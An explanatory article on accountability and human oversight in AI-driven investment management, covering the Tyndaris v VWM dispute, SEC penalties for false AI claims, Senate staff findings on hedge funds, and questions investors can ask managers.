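An investor who loses money can avoid the question of who chose the trade by arguing about what the manager promised. The investment company VWM did this in an English case, *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*. In 2017 it had hired Tyndaris, a manager in Monaco, to run an account on signals from a supercomputer called K1. Simmons & Simmons, who read the parties' legal submissions, report that K1 was supposed to predict market sentiment from news and social media. VWM had wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias.

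Live trading began in December 2017. VWM lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, and demanded that Tyndaris stop trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

The amount invested, measured by the account's notional size, peaked at $2.5 billion. If it was near that level in February, the worst day's loss was 0.8% of it, which could happen to a sound strategy. The two sides instead disputed how Tyndaris had tested K1, whether the firm had the expertise to run it, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The last point was awkward for both sides, since the client had asked for no intervention but expected the manager to act prudently. No court appears to have decided the case on its merits, so it sets no precedent.

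Simmons & Simmons expected managers to try the defence that "the computer did it", and doubted that it would impress a court. Air Canada has since tried a similar defence outside finance, suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal held the airline liable for the chatbot, a ruling that Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) cite in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*.

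Regulators also punish false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced penalties of $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions, both investment advisers. Delphia had advertised that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, which it could not do. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. That October, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and its owner over false claims about an AI trading platform. In 2025 US authorities accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers were making them by hand.

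These firms allegedly claimed more automation than they had. Overstating human oversight could mislead investors just as badly and may be harder to detect, because a firm can truthfully say that a person approves every trade even if that person spends ten seconds on each.

A promise not to intervene can also conflict with investors' interests. If a FINQ employee blocked a foolish but legal purchase, investors might be better off, but the fund would not be operating as it had described. A manager who wants the freedom to step in during a crisis has to say so beforehand, as Aspect does.

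### What investors can ask

Investors often get little detail about how people oversee a fund's AI. In a June 2024 report, majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described how six hedge fund firms, including Citadel, Bridgewater and Renaissance, used AI. All six told the staff that people reviewed their systems and trading decisions, but none specified when a person had to intervene. The firms gave investors only general information about AI and did not explain how or when they reviewed it.

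Several firms did not consider their systems AI, although the systems met a definition Congress had written into law. An investor who asks a firm whether it uses AI could therefore get an honest "no" even if the firm's models choose most of its trades.

The committee's staff wanted regulators to require standard audits, and an audit trail for any trade that involved AI. They cited a proposed SEC rule on conflicts of interest in predictive software as one of the few signs of progress, but the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

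Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in Form ADV, the public form that advisers file with the SEC. Only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it, though others may have had one they didn't mention. The researchers also report that 88% of finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for AI agents. Respondents chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

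If a supplier changes a model that a fund depends on, the change could alter the fund's returns without setting off any alarm, because no single part of the system has failed. Under RTS 6, the firm is still accountable, since it remains fully responsible for software it buys, but in practice nobody at the firm may notice the change.

Large investors usually send a manager a questionnaire before they invest, and the answers are usually confidential. The questions below draw on concerns raised by the Senate staff, by Aldridge and Krawciw, and in the CFA Institute article.

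| Question | An answer that reveals little | Evidence worth requesting |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves trades, models and changes to limits? | "Humans are always in the loop" | The last ten approvals of each kind, with names and the time spent |
| How often do people override the model? | "Only in exceptional circumstances" | Yearly counts and the result of a shadow portfolio |
| What happens when a supplier changes its model? | "We monitor our vendors" | Test results from the last change |
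| Has the model stayed within its limits? | "It has never breached one" | A list of every limit that anyone has widened, and why |
| Can you explain your positions? | "Our process is fully transparent" | An explanation of a holding that the investor picks on the spot |

A manager may fairly keep the details of signals private, but a refusal to provide even counts of approvals and overrides is more worrying.

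### A signature or a log

A named approver gives clients and regulators someone to question. The approver can explain what seemed risky at the time and which alternatives the firm considered. Expecting those questions also gives the approver a reason to look carefully before signing.

Requiring a person to sign off on each trade can make them answerable for a decision that the model made. If the model produces 400 trades a day, spending 30 seconds on each takes three hours and 20 minutes, and half a minute is enough to check little more than the name and the size. Personal blame can also lead the approver to veto too many trades, because they may lose their job over a losing trade they approved, while nobody will blame them for blocking a profitable one.

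A fully automated system can keep better records than a person. Its log can contain the exact data, model version and limits behind every order, and the firm can rerun a deterministic model to confirm that it makes the same choice. People forget their reasons or make them sound better afterwards. An AI agent's written reasons may be no more reliable than a person's, and the firm cannot always rerun the agent to check them.

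Even a perfect log won't show a client why the firm thought the risk was worth taking. Someone needs to have made that judgement by the time the firm approves the model and its limits. These decisions are few enough for a person to study. Reviewing 400 trades a day for half a minute each would take about 70 hours in a month of 21 working days. If the firm makes four important model changes a month, the same person could instead spend more than 17 hours on each change.

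A regulator could then trace any trade to a model version, and that version to someone who had time to understand it. The concentrated portfolio would still be a hard case, because every approver might have worked carefully without thinking of the missing limit. Under the UK regime, the FCA could penalise the senior manager for a resulting breach only if it showed that reasonable steps would have included looking for that gap.
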